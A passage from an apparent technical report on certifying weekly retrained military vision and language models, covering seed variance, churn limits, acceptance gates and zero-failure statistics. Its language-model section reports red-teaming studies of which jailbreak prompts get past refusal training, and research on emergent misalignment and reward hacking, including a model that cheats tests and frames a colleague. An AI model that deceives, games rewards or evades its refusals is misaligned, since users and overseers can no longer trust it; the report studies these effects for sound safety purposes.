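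Even where the line holds, it describes very different models with a wide range of in-distribution scores. Models retrained by one pipeline have almost the same in-distribution score, and the small differences are mostly due to chance. Among Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks, accuracy on ordinary photographs explained less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy on each of three shifted test sets. The line can help a developer choose between designs, but it is almost no help in judging whether this Monday's model is better in snow than last Monday's.

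Higher accuracy on familiar data can also come with lower accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. The vehicle model would behave this way if extra training on July footage made it rely more on shadows, which would raise its July score and lower its winter score. A pipeline that automatically keeps the version with the best July score would then keep one that does worse in winter.

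Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies missed the inverse pattern. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the pattern disappeared, and the plot showed models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar hospitals but very different accuracy on the new one.

An overall score can also hide a subset of cases on which models that do better in-distribution tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested 1,800 models on 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Accuracy on all these X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with in-distribution accuracy, but on a subset of 55,000 the correlation was -0.60. The researchers had searched for a subset with this property, which makes it weaker evidence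 than a group chosen in advance. But they confirmed the pattern on models not used in the search, and subsets chosen at random did not show it. Such subsets varied widely in size, and in a collection of drawings the largest was only 6 percent of the images.

Researchers now doubt that the line is as general as it first seemed. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most datasets on which the line holds do not contain shifts that make shortcuts harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the line. Military footage could have both problems, since people may label it in a hurry and an enemy has a strong incentive to make shortcuts harmful.

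### From average agreement to a certificate

Most of this evidence concerns averages, and average disagreement can hide a single bad model, as an average error rate can. Suppose 49 of 50 retrained models disagree with one another on 1 percent of frames, and the fiftieth disagrees with each of them on 40 percent. The average disagreement over all pairs is only 2.6 percent. That figure might support a certificate that the pipeline's models are acceptable on average, but not that every model is acceptable.

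If one run in 25 goes wrong, the rate implied by the two exceptions in PolyPythias, a pipeline that retrains weekly has an 88 percent chance of producing at least one bad model in a year. At the largest size, two of the ten runs went wrong. That rate would mean about ten bad models a year, although ten runs are too few to estimate it well.

A short in-distribution test of each new model would catch these failures, because the failing models did poorly on ordinary questions. Predicting the failures earlier would save little training, since van der Wal and colleagues needed records from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict them reliably. A rare model that fails despite a normal in-distribution score is more dangerous, like the BERT model that failed on every swap of subject and object. Neither its score nor agreement among the other models reveals the failure.

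### Fixed seeds and replicable learning

Developers can also try to make retrained models agree. The simplest method, fixing every seed and removing hardware nondeterminism, does not keep the next model close to the last one, because a tiny change early in training is enough to produce a different model. Summers and Dinneen found this, and Jordan replicated their result and saw a similar effect after changing only the first batch of training data.

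A fixed seed would be more useful if the learning algorithm returned the same model from different data. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, defined algorithms with this property. They called them reproducible, and later work calls them replicable. Let D1 and D2 be two sets of training data drawn independently from the same source, and let both runs use the same random choices r. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every possible source,

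A(D1, r) = A(D2, r) with probability at least 1 - ρ.

The shared r stands for an ordinary random seed, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out.

Suppose two teams use such an algorithm to estimate what share of vehicles are trucks. From separate footage, they get initial estimates of 52.3 and 52.7 percent. They then use the shared seed to place a grid with lines 10 percentage points apart at a random position, and each team reports the midpoint of the grid cell that contains its estimate. They report different numbers only if a grid line falls between 52.3 and 52.7, which has a 4 percent chance of happening (0.4/10). The drawback is that this rounding can add up to 5 percentage points of error to the original sampling error.

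To make mismatches rarer without a coarser grid, the teams need estimates that are closer together, which takes more data. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that for basic estimates like this one, the amount of data grows in proportion to 1/ρ², so reducing the chance of a mismatch from 10 percent to 1 percent takes about 100 times as much data.

The guarantee covers new data from the same source, such as a second sample of July footage, but not January footage, which comes from a different source. It also does not mean the model works in winter, because an algorithm that returned the shadow model every time would be perfectly replicable.

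The full guarantee is also impossible for some very simple tasks. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025) note in *Approximate Replicability in Learning* that no replicable algorithm can learn a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as "call it a truck if it is longer than x meters". They therefore study weaker guarantees. One requires only that, for any given input, two runs give the same answer with probability above 1 - ρ. Another allows the two models to disagree on a small share of inputs.

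Developers can make any ordinary learning algorithm meet either weaker requirement by running it many times and combining the results, but the number of runs again grows roughly as 1/ρ². Ignoring constants, a ρ of 5 percent requires 400 training runs for each release. Hopkins and colleagues also show that two runs can agree exactly if they share a pool of unlabeled data, although this takes more labeled data than ordinary learning does.

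### Averaging several models

A similar method that needs less computation is to train a moderate number of models and use their majority answer. Suppose 30 percent of the models from a pipeline rely on shadows and the other 70 percent on shape. A team that fields one model has a 30 percent chance of getting one that relies on shadows. If the team fields 25 models and uses the majority answer, models that rely on shadows will be the majority only about 2 percent of the time.

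Voting makes things worse if the shares are reversed. With 70 percent shadow models, a single model has a 30 percent chance of relying on shape, but a group of 25 has only a 2 percent chance of a shape majority. Voting makes a pipeline return its most common behavior more consistently, whether or not that behavior is good. It does not help with a defect that all the models share, and its result remains unstable where the models split almost evenly.

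Voting often raises ordinary accuracy too. When Jordan trained image classifiers without the usual random alterations of the training images, single models averaged 87.5 percent accuracy and a large group reached 91.2 percent. However, 25 models need about 25 times as much computation for each frame, which may be too much for a drone. Developers can train one small model to imitate the group, but this adds another training run with its own random choices, so the small model needs testing too.

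### Staying close to the previous model

The pipeline could also start each Sunday from the previous model's weights instead of random ones, which experiments suggest would help the retrained models agree. Jordan found that a small change to one weight affects the final model less the later in training it happens, and a run that starts from a trained model is already very late in training. In the Camelyon17 experiment by Teney and colleagues, retraining the last layer with new seeds changed accuracy on the new hospital very little with the rest of the network frozen. Accuracy varied much more between networks trained from different seeds.

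Reusing weights does not always make retrained models agree. The 100 BERT models all started from the same pre-trained weights, but fine-tuning still produced different solutions. Reusing weights also preserves defects. If last week's model relied on shadows, training on more July footage does nothing to discourage that. Each new model's behavior also depends on every model before it, so a certificate would have to specify the starting model as well as the pipeline.

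A more direct method is to penalize churn, the share of inputs on which the new model's answer differs from the old one's. Training normally minimizes the error on labeled examples. With a churn penalty it minimizes

error + k × disagreement with the old model,

where a larger k keeps the new model closer to the old one. If k is too large, the model cannot learn what it was retrained for. When pickups start to carry mortars, the old answer "private car" is wrong, and the penalty still pulls toward it.

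Churn is useful to a certifier because it limits how much worse the new model can be. The new model can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where their answers differ, so in any conditions Q,

err(new, Q) is at most err(old, Q) + churn in Q.

Suppose a full test campaign found that the old model had a 5 percent error rate in winter, and the retrained model gives a different answer on 2 percent of winter frames. The retrained model's winter error rate is then at most 7 percent. Engineers could measure this disagreement, called churn, in hours on stored footage, because they only need to compare the two models' answers and don't need labels.

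However, the stored frames must represent the winter in which the model will be used, because a churn penalty applied to July footage controls churn only in July. The limit also rises with each retraining if each model is compared only with its predecessor. With 2 percent churn each time, it reaches 11 percent after three retrainings. Comparing every new model with the one that went through the full campaign avoids this accumulation. Even then, the changes can be concentrated in one group. If ambulances are 2 percent of all vehicles, 2 percent churn is enough for the new model to get every ambulance wrong.

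### Stress tests and domain constraints

All these methods make models more alike, but they don't determine whether the models rely on the right features. To control that, developers have to add information that the training data lack, which they can do through the training pipeline. If the pipeline randomly darkens, lightens or removes the shadows in July frames while keeping the labels, shadows no longer predict the label and the model has to use other features.

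Random alterations of this kind, called data augmentation, also tend to make models more alike. Jordan lowered a classifier's average accuracy to 87.5 percent in two ways, and removing augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as removing 80 percent of the training data. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation greatly reduced the variation on data from the new hospital but did not eliminate it.

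Developers can also produce varied models on purpose and then choose among them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes training several models at once with a penalty when two of them respond to the same features of an input. A further penalty keeps the models from relying on variations that do not occur in natural images. The resulting models all fit the training data but use different features. In the drone example, one might use shape, another shadows and a third the road surface.

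Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad point out that in-distribution scores cannot identify the best of these models without further assumptions. Choosing one requires either data from shifted conditions or knowledge of the task. For example, an analyst who knows that winter skies remove shadows could reject the shadow model without any winter footage, if they can tell what the model relies on.

With weekly retraining, this choice has to be automated as a stress test among the pipeline's final checks. Selecting models on shifted data makes more sense than on ordinary data, because Jordan found real differences between models under shift and almost none without it. But as with the 50 ResNet models, a good result under one shift is poor evidence about another. Among Jordan's 1,000 networks, accuracy on sketches was unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet.

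## Language models given the same safety training

The experiments so far mostly measured whether retrained models give correct answers. Developers also train language models to refuse certain requests, and a model that refused reliably before retraining may not do so afterwards. Suppose an armed force uses a language model to search and summarize intelligence reports. Testers spend weeks trying to make it reveal informants' names, and they record which prompts succeed. Once the developer retrains the model in the same way, that record is useful only if the new model fails on the same prompts.

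Chang and colleagues, whose repeated training runs illustrated hardware nondeterminism earlier, designed an experiment to measure this. They know of no earlier study that trained a language model more than once on the same data, gave each copy the same safety training, and compared which prompts got past it.

### 150 models from 25 data recipes

Language models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained with 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing, filtering and mixing the pretraining text. For each recipe, they used three models with one billion weights each and different pretraining seeds. They gave all 75 models the same safety post-training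 twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

They then gave every model 3,212 hostile prompts and collected 20 responses to each. A language model judge labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that were non-refusals, and its failure pattern is the set of its failure rates on all the prompts. The researchers compared models by the correlation between their failure patterns. This correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of failure. If one model fails exactly half as often as another on every prompt, their patterns still have a correlation of 1.

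Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this noise with a standard formula,

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R_a × R_b),

where R_a and R_b are the reliabilities of the two models' patterns. Reliability is the correlation to expect if someone measured the same model again with 20 new responses per prompt. To estimate it, the researchers correlated the rates from each model's odd-numbered responses with those from its even-numbered ones. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full set is 2h/(1 + h). In one group of twelve models, reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953, and models that differed only in post-training seed had an observed correlation of 0.930. With a reliability of 0.944 for both models, the corrected value is 0.930/0.944, or about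 0.985.

A repeat of the post-training supports the correction. The researchers post-trained twelve models again from the same starting weights and seeds, changing only how they divided part of the work among GPUs. The old and new versions had slightly different weights, but their corrected correlation was 0.9999.

The table gives the main results. A reliable failure is a prompt that gets past a model at least nine times in ten. The last column is based on a subset of prompts built from 91 attack templates. It shows how often a template that beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model did worse than that same template on the other model.

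| What differs between the two models | Correlation of failure patterns | Reliable failures that recur | Template rankings that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating the post-training barely changes the failure pattern. A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Pretraining a model again on the same data therefore changes which prompts it fails on nearly as much as pretraining it on different data. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 recipes.

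Even a correlation of 0.811 may overstate how much the recipe determines, because almost any model refuses the plainest harmful requests and fails on the strongest attacks. When Chang and colleagues subtracted each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty on a subset of 1,212 prompts, the difference in correlation between repeating only post-training and repeating pretraining grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

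If the intelligence model's testers have a list of 100 prompts that reliably get past it, about 61 of those would also reliably get past a model from a new pretraining run. If the new model has about as many reliable failures as the old one, roughly 39 percent of them would be missing from the list. The testers might also prepare for the wrong kind of attack. The most effective attack template stayed the most effective after a new pretraining run in only 27 percent of model pairs, compared with 67 percent after new post-training.

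A model's failure pattern can be used to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and matched its failure pattern to the most similar one among the models with the other post-training seed. They identified the right pretraining run every time, and 98 percent of the time with only 50 random prompts. A certifier might use such a test to detect that a supplier has replaced the underlying model without saying so. However, the researchers tried it only on models with the same post-training data, so it might not work after a different kind of fine-tuning.

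### Repeating a run from its own seed

Keeping a tested model's code, data and random seed may not be enough to recreate its behavior. Chang and colleagues pretrained two copies of one model from its original seed. Averaged over the three pairings of the original and the copies, the failure patterns correlated at 0.844, only slightly higher than for models from different seeds. Reusing the seed recovered less than a fifth of the agreement lost with a new seed.

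The researchers also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the order of the data. Neither measurably raised the correlation, which was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for models that shared neither. On 1,774 harmless prompts, reruns from the same seed agreed slightly less (0.819) than models from different seeds (0.851).

In a separate check, runs with the same seed had different weights after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the weights of the original run and its first repeat was 94 percent of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed. The researchers had not switched on deterministic computation. Without it, a developer cannot recover the model that the testers examined from a description of the training process alone, and so has to keep the weights.

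These results suggest that when armed forces fine-tune a supplier's model, its refusals will change little if they keep the same pretrained weights and repeat only the post-training. If the supplier pretrains a new version, testers should expect a new set of failures, even if the supplier truthfully reports that the data and safety training are unchanged. The Pentagon's plan to field new commercial models within 30 days of release would make such changes frequent.

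For some behaviors, fine-tuning can matter more than pretraining. The 100 BERT models described earlier shared their pretraining but still differed greatly in how they handled word order. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed answers to ordinary tasks more than a new pretraining seed did. Certifiers would have to find out which stage matters most for each behavior they care about.

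### How often models fail and which prompts succeed

The data recipe affected how often a model failed much more than it affected which prompts succeeded. Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the variance in the models' overall failure rates to the data recipe, 32 percent to the pretraining run within a recipe, and 19 percent to the post-training seed. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 70 percent for the recipe's share.

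The two results are compatible because the overall rate is an average over thousands of prompts, so two models can have the same failure rate while failing on different prompts. A training pipeline may therefore be a better predictor of how often a model fails than of which prompts it fails on.

Even the failure rate varies among models trained with the same recipe. A single model's rate differed from its recipe's average with a standard deviation of 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes' averages differed from one another. When the researchers ranked two recipes by testing one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4 percent of the time. Suppose a recipe's models fail 50 percent of the time on average, and their rates follow a bell curve with that standard deviation. Almost all of the models would meet a limit of 60 percent, but more than a quarter would exceed a limit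 of 52 percent.

A predictable failure rate is useful when all failures are about equally harmful, as they might be if the only consequence is a rude answer. It is less useful when one failure could expose an informant, because the authority then needs to know whether that particular request succeeds. Old prompts are still worth running on a new model. The 10 percent of prompts that most often got past one model succeeded 93 percent as often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. But these prompts cannot reveal weaknesses that only the new model has.

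Chang and colleagues' largest models had one billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. The loss of agreement after a new pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Models from different seeds may agree more at larger sizes, as they did in the PolyPythias experiments, but three sizes from one recipe are too few to establish a trend. All the models shared one family of architectures and one post-training procedure. But the researchers replaced the safety data for one recipe and found almost the same loss of agreement, 0.178 compared with 0.175.

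The researchers measured only refusal, so the results do not show whether a retrained model would summarize reports accurately. The judge also made many mistakes. It put the average failure rate at 52.8 percent, but an audit with human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8 percent. When two of the researchers labeled responses from four models, they still found that models sharing a pretraining run agreed more. The effect was smaller with their labels than with the judge's, at 0.156 compared with 0.203 before noise correction.

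### Harmless fine-tuning with five seeds

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets. They ran each fine-tuning with five random seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled.

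In every case the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the original, so the weakening was a shared defect. The size of the increase depended partly on the training seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of the requests across five training seeds. Some of that range comes from randomness in the model's choice of words. With 440 requests, this randomness alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so five scores would typically span less than 5 points. The 9-point range suggests that the seed mattered too, though Fraser and colleagues selected it as the widest of many comparisons.

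When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, however, the model became safer than the original. They attribute this to safeguards that OpenAI adds during fine-tuning or use. Customers cannot inspect such safeguards or stop the company from changing them, so an authority could not examine every step of a pipeline it certified if that pipeline relied on such a service.

Two models can also pass the same safety tests and then respond differently to the next round of training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model and gave each a different final batch of text, equal to about 1 percent of its training so far. After identical instruction training, the copies scored within about one point of one another on refusal, capability and following instructions. The researchers then trained all six on the same ordinary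 preference data, which consist of pairs of answers marked to show which one people prefer. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy whose final batch was web text and by 24.0 points in the copy whose final batch was safety-related text. Changing the random seed of the later stages had little effect on these figures.

The same thing could happen between two updates in a pipeline that starts each retraining from the previous model. Lu and colleagues show that safety tests, which measure a model's current behavior, can miss a difference that appears only after more training.

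### Misalignment on one seed and not another

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write computer code with hidden security flaws sometimes also begins to give deceptive or violent answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, raise the concern that a defense ministry might fine-tune a model to refuse less often and end up with one that deceives its users.

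Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on flawed code and separately on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The researchers counted a model as misaligned if its score was significantly lower after the flawed code than after the secure code. Of the 11 models with results for two seeds, two counted as misaligned on both seeds, three on only one, and six on neither. The twelfth model had no result for a second seed.

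The three mixed results are partly due to the cutoff for statistical significance. Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.06 points on one seed and 0.99 on the other, and the smaller loss had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. All three models scored lower on both seeds, but the larger loss was 1.7 to 2.9 times the smaller one, so the seed seems to have affected the size of the change more than its direction.

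Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the fine-tuning early, because most models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. The right stopping point can depend on the random seed. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 on one seed, but on the other this held only up to step 12. A certified pipeline that always stopped at step 24, based on the better run, would have produced a misaligned model on the other seed. The developer would have to check each run during training.

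When the training examples were closer to the behavior being tested, the outcome was more consistent. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the effect by varying the learning-rate schedule of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. No run stayed much better aligned than the others while learning the advice equally well. With such data, most of the harm comes from a defect the models share. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect quirks of the training data and the tests.

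Results also vary when models learn by trial and error. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rewarded models for passing programming tests that they could cheat on, then checked whether those that learned to cheat behaved badly elsewhere. In one check, a seven-billion-parameter model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65 percent of trials after training with one random seed and in 39 percent after training with another. Its average over all the checks differed much less, at 12.8 and 10.0 percent. Two runs are only weak evidence, but they fit the finding on refusals that an overall rate can vary less than the individual failures behind it.

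### Four or five runs per condition

Most studies of safety training use very few runs, though Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is more careful than most. They tested whether first training a model on documents that describe cheating on programming tasks as acceptable would keep it well behaved after it learned to cheat. The documents made its behavior worse. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and five runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36.

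Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only the actual division puts the four highest scores in the group of four. The p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs. This is good evidence that the documents raised the average. It is much weaker evidence about the worst model that either procedure could produce, and even the four runs with the documents differ by as much as 0.18.

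Jose and Stastny also warn that pooling the test responses from several runs can make the error bars too small, because only four or five models produced the thousands of responses. They therefore repeated their analysis with each run counted as a single observation.

Other studies have even fewer repeated training runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds of safety training on an eight-billion-parameter model. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between seeds, and the rate of refusing harmless requests by up to 8. *SHARD* (2026) generated new responses from its existing models because retraining every model with several seeds would have taken too many resources. This measures the randomness in one model's answers, but not how a model from another training run would behave.

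This is largely because rerunning pretraining takes so much compute. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours for each pretraining rerun, compared with about 30 to post-train a model. Even they did only three pretraining runs per data recipe. If one run in ten produced a seriously unsafe model, there would be a 73 percent chance that none of three runs would do so.

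## Certifying a pipeline by training it many times

The most direct way to certify a pipeline is to run it many times before approval, stress-test every model, and work out how often it produces a bad one. A model is bad if its error rate under the conditions of use, err(f, Q), is above the limit t. Let p be the share of bad models among all those the pipeline could return. The certificate would set an upper bound on p. It could not guarantee that every model is acceptable, because the next run could produce a bad model however many earlier runs were good.

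### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the engineers train n models independently and none is bad. Each run had a probability of 1 - p of producing a good model, so n good models in a row had a probability of (1 - p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

If the share of bad models were any larger, at least one would have turned up more than 95 percent of the time. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) uses this formula for factory goods. Doctors face the same problem when estimating the risk of complications that have not happened yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them of a shortcut, 3/n, which works for n above 30.

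| Runs without a bad model | 95% upper limit on the share of bad models |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Experiments with ten or fifty seeds, like those described earlier, are therefore too small to certify much, even if every model had passed.

The limit is an upper bound on p, not an estimate of it, and p could be zero. A fairly good pipeline can fail the test. If 1 percent of its models are bad, 59 runs have a 45 percent chance of producing at least one bad model. The engineers could allow for this by planning 93 runs and accepting one bad model, which supports the same 5 percent limit, but they have to choose that plan before they start. A pipeline with exactly 5 percent bad models has just under a 5 percent chance of 59 clean runs, so a developer who submits 20 such pipelines, or 20 trivial variants of one, has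 a 63 percent chance that at least one passes.

A language-model experiment shows that 20 clean runs prove little. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. In one variant, they had also taught it to open with "Thanks for the question." whenever a certain marker ended the prompt. Halfway through training, all 20 runs followed this rule perfectly, which supports an upper limit of 14 percent on the failure rate. By the end, one run no longer did, which raises the limit to 22 percent.

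The share of bad models also depends on what the user requires. In the main experiment, each of the 20 models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles and admitted between 26 and 90 percent of its failures. Ten of the 20 admitted failure less often than the starting model, so half the runs would be bad if the user required a model to admit failure at least as often as before.

### A year of weekly retraining

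A 5 percent limit lets a weekly pipeline take a 5 percent risk of producing a bad model 52 times a year. If p is 5 percent, the chance that all 52 models are good is 0.95^52, or 7 percent, which gives the 93 percent chance mentioned earlier of fielding at least one bad model. To bring the yearly chance down to about 5 percent, p would have to be 0.1 percent. Showing that p is that low takes 2,995 clean runs, as many models as the pipeline would produce in 58 years.

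An acceptance gate reduces the risk with far fewer runs. This is a fixed set of tests and thresholds that every retrained model must pass before release, and some regulators of medical devices already rely on such gates. Suppose the drone team's gate catches 90 percent of bad models and wrongly rejects 2 percent of good ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are bad and 950 are good. The gate lets through 5 of the bad ones and 931 of the good ones, so the bad share among released models is 5/936, or about 0.53 percent. If the team retrains after each rejection until a model passes, it releases 52 models a year, and the chance that at least one is bad is

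1 - (1 - 0.0053)^52, or about 24 percent.

The gate adds three or four training runs a year. If the pipeline had also produced 299 clean runs, so that p is at most 1 percent, the same gate would lower the yearly chance to about 5 percent.

These yearly figures assume that each week's model is good or bad independently of the others. That isn't true of a pipeline that starts each retraining from the previous weights, because a defect the gate misses in March is likely to still be there in April. The average number of bad weeks would still be about 0.28 a year, but they would come in streaks, so most years would have none and an unlucky year might have ten. The gate would not end such a streak, since a test that missed the defect once will probably miss it again.

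The engineers also need to test the gate on bad models to confirm that it catches at least 90 percent of them. To establish this with 95 percent confidence, they would need it to catch 29 out of 29. If 5 percent of the pipeline's models are bad, producing 29 bad ones takes about 580 runs. The engineers could get them in far fewer runs by making bad models deliberately, for instance by training on frames in which only the shadow identifies the vehicle, but these may be easier to catch than models that go wrong by accident.

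### When the footage changes

According to ASTM, the bound applies to future output only "so long as the process remains in statistical control," meaning that results may vary by chance but the underlying share of bad items must stay constant. Weekly retraining on new footage gives no reason to expect a constant share. In the notation f = A(D, r), 59 runs on July's footage sample the randomness r 59 times but the data D only once.

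New data complicates certification even if the new footage comes from exactly the same source as the old. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish how good a particular trained model is from how good a training algorithm is on average over new training sets and seeds, two questions that people often treat as one. The first is easy to answer with some held-out data. They prove a limit on how well any black-box test can answer the second. In such a test, testers can run the algorithm as often as they like, on real, resampled or synthetic data, but cannot reason from its code.

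Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that a pipeline's average error rate is below 5 percent, without assuming anything about the pipeline or the source of the data. Suppose also that the pipeline's models in fact never err. By Luo and Barber's formula, testers who have ten times as much data as one training run uses have at most about an 8 percent chance of certifying the pipeline. In a simple and nearly optimal test, testers split the data into separate training sets, train once on each, check each model on one new example, and count the errors. The error-free pipeline is certain to pass once there are 59 training sets, the same number as in the zero-failure bound and for the same reason. If one run uses 1,000 hours of footage, the test needs about 59,000 hours.

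A black-box pipeline could work on all the data the testers own and fail badly when the training set contains a kind of frame they have never collected. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee without assumptions, but real pipelines are probably better behaved, so a reasonable estimate may still be possible. Very stable algorithms are an exception. If removing one of n training examples changes the loss on a new case by much less than 1/n on average, all the models are about equally good and testing one is enough. Luo and Barber show that weaker stability does not help at all. The finding that retrained image classifiers have nearly the same true accuracy suggests that some pipelines come close to this exception on familiar data, but it is little evidence of how they would behave in snow.

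If the conditions of use change as well, p can rise sharply. Suppose half of the pipeline's models rely on shadows, and the first snow makes them bad. The same gate now passes 5 bad models for every 49 good ones, so 9.3 percent of released models are bad. Over eight weeks of snow, the chance of fielding at least one bad model is 54 percent. If every model were bad, retraining until one passed would always end in the release of a bad model, after about ten attempts. A certificate should therefore cap the number of attempts.

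Engineers could vary the training data as well as the random seed by taking each past week, training a model on the footage available at the time, and testing it on footage from the following weeks. This is closer to what happens in the field. But consecutive training sets share most of their footage, and 59 weekly models cover little more than one winter, so they provide far less evidence than 59 independent runs. The footage also can't show what the enemy will do next year.

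The certificate would have to fix the hardware and batch settings along with the code, because differences in rounding can change how a trained model behaves. Feng, Goodman and colleagues held the seed and the data order constant and changed only how each batch of examples was divided for processing. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Across six such settings, the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 19 to 85 percent, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33 and 46 percent. Five repeats with an unchanged setting gave results identical to the last bit. If a developer samples the pipeline on one cluster and then produces the fielded models on newer processors, the sample may describe a different pipeline.

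### What the stress tests miss

A clean record means only that the tests found nothing. If the tests miss a share m of bad models and never flag a good one, ASTM's formula divides the upper limit by 1 - m. With tests that miss half of all bad models, the limit after 59 clean runs rises from about 5 percent to 9.9 percent, and it takes 119 clean runs to bring it back to 5. ASTM allows this correction only when the inspection's error rates are well understood. For a failure that nobody thought to test, m is 1 and the runs give no limit. For example, the models from three thousand runs, all tested in fog and blur, could share a weakness to camouflage nets.

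Tests also become less useful when they are reused. If the team checks every Monday's model on the same 1,000 winter frames and adjusts the pipeline after each failure, it gradually fits the pipeline to those frames. Choosing the models that score best on a fixed test set has a similar effect. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that small changes to an image will not alter a model's answer, and compares how seeds perform on two test sets. The correlation between the two was at least 0.966 for models that read handwritten digits, but as low as 0.311 for models trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, where some of the models that looked best had mostly been lucky.

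Small losses can add up, as churn does, when a gate compares each model only with its predecessor. If the gate tolerates a loss of half a percentage point each week, every model could pass and accuracy could still fall by 26 points in a year. Drug regulators call such gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated repeated updates and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules, including one that tested each candidate against the current model at a fixed significance level. Two stricter policies, which limit the errors made over the whole sequence of approvals, controlled the decline and still let most useful updates through.

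Those policies judge each candidate only on data collected after the developer has proposed it, so no model or pipeline can have adapted to the test. The drone team would have to label new footage every week and delay each release until that footage arrives. The simulations also assume that the population stays constant. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such error control holds only if the data keep the same distribution. But the drone team cannot keep its old test frames, because, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn, test data that no longer match the operational environment hide real problems. Each time the team replaces the frames, a 95 percent score is no longer comparable with the same score from the month before.

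### One model on a thousand drones

Even a correct limit on p can be a misleading measure of the risk to a fleet. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 fuzes and each has a 5 percent chance of being defective. About 50 will be defective, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. Now suppose the pipeline makes one model, also with a 5 percent chance of being bad, and the team copies it to 1,000 drones. The average number of drones with a bad model is again 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

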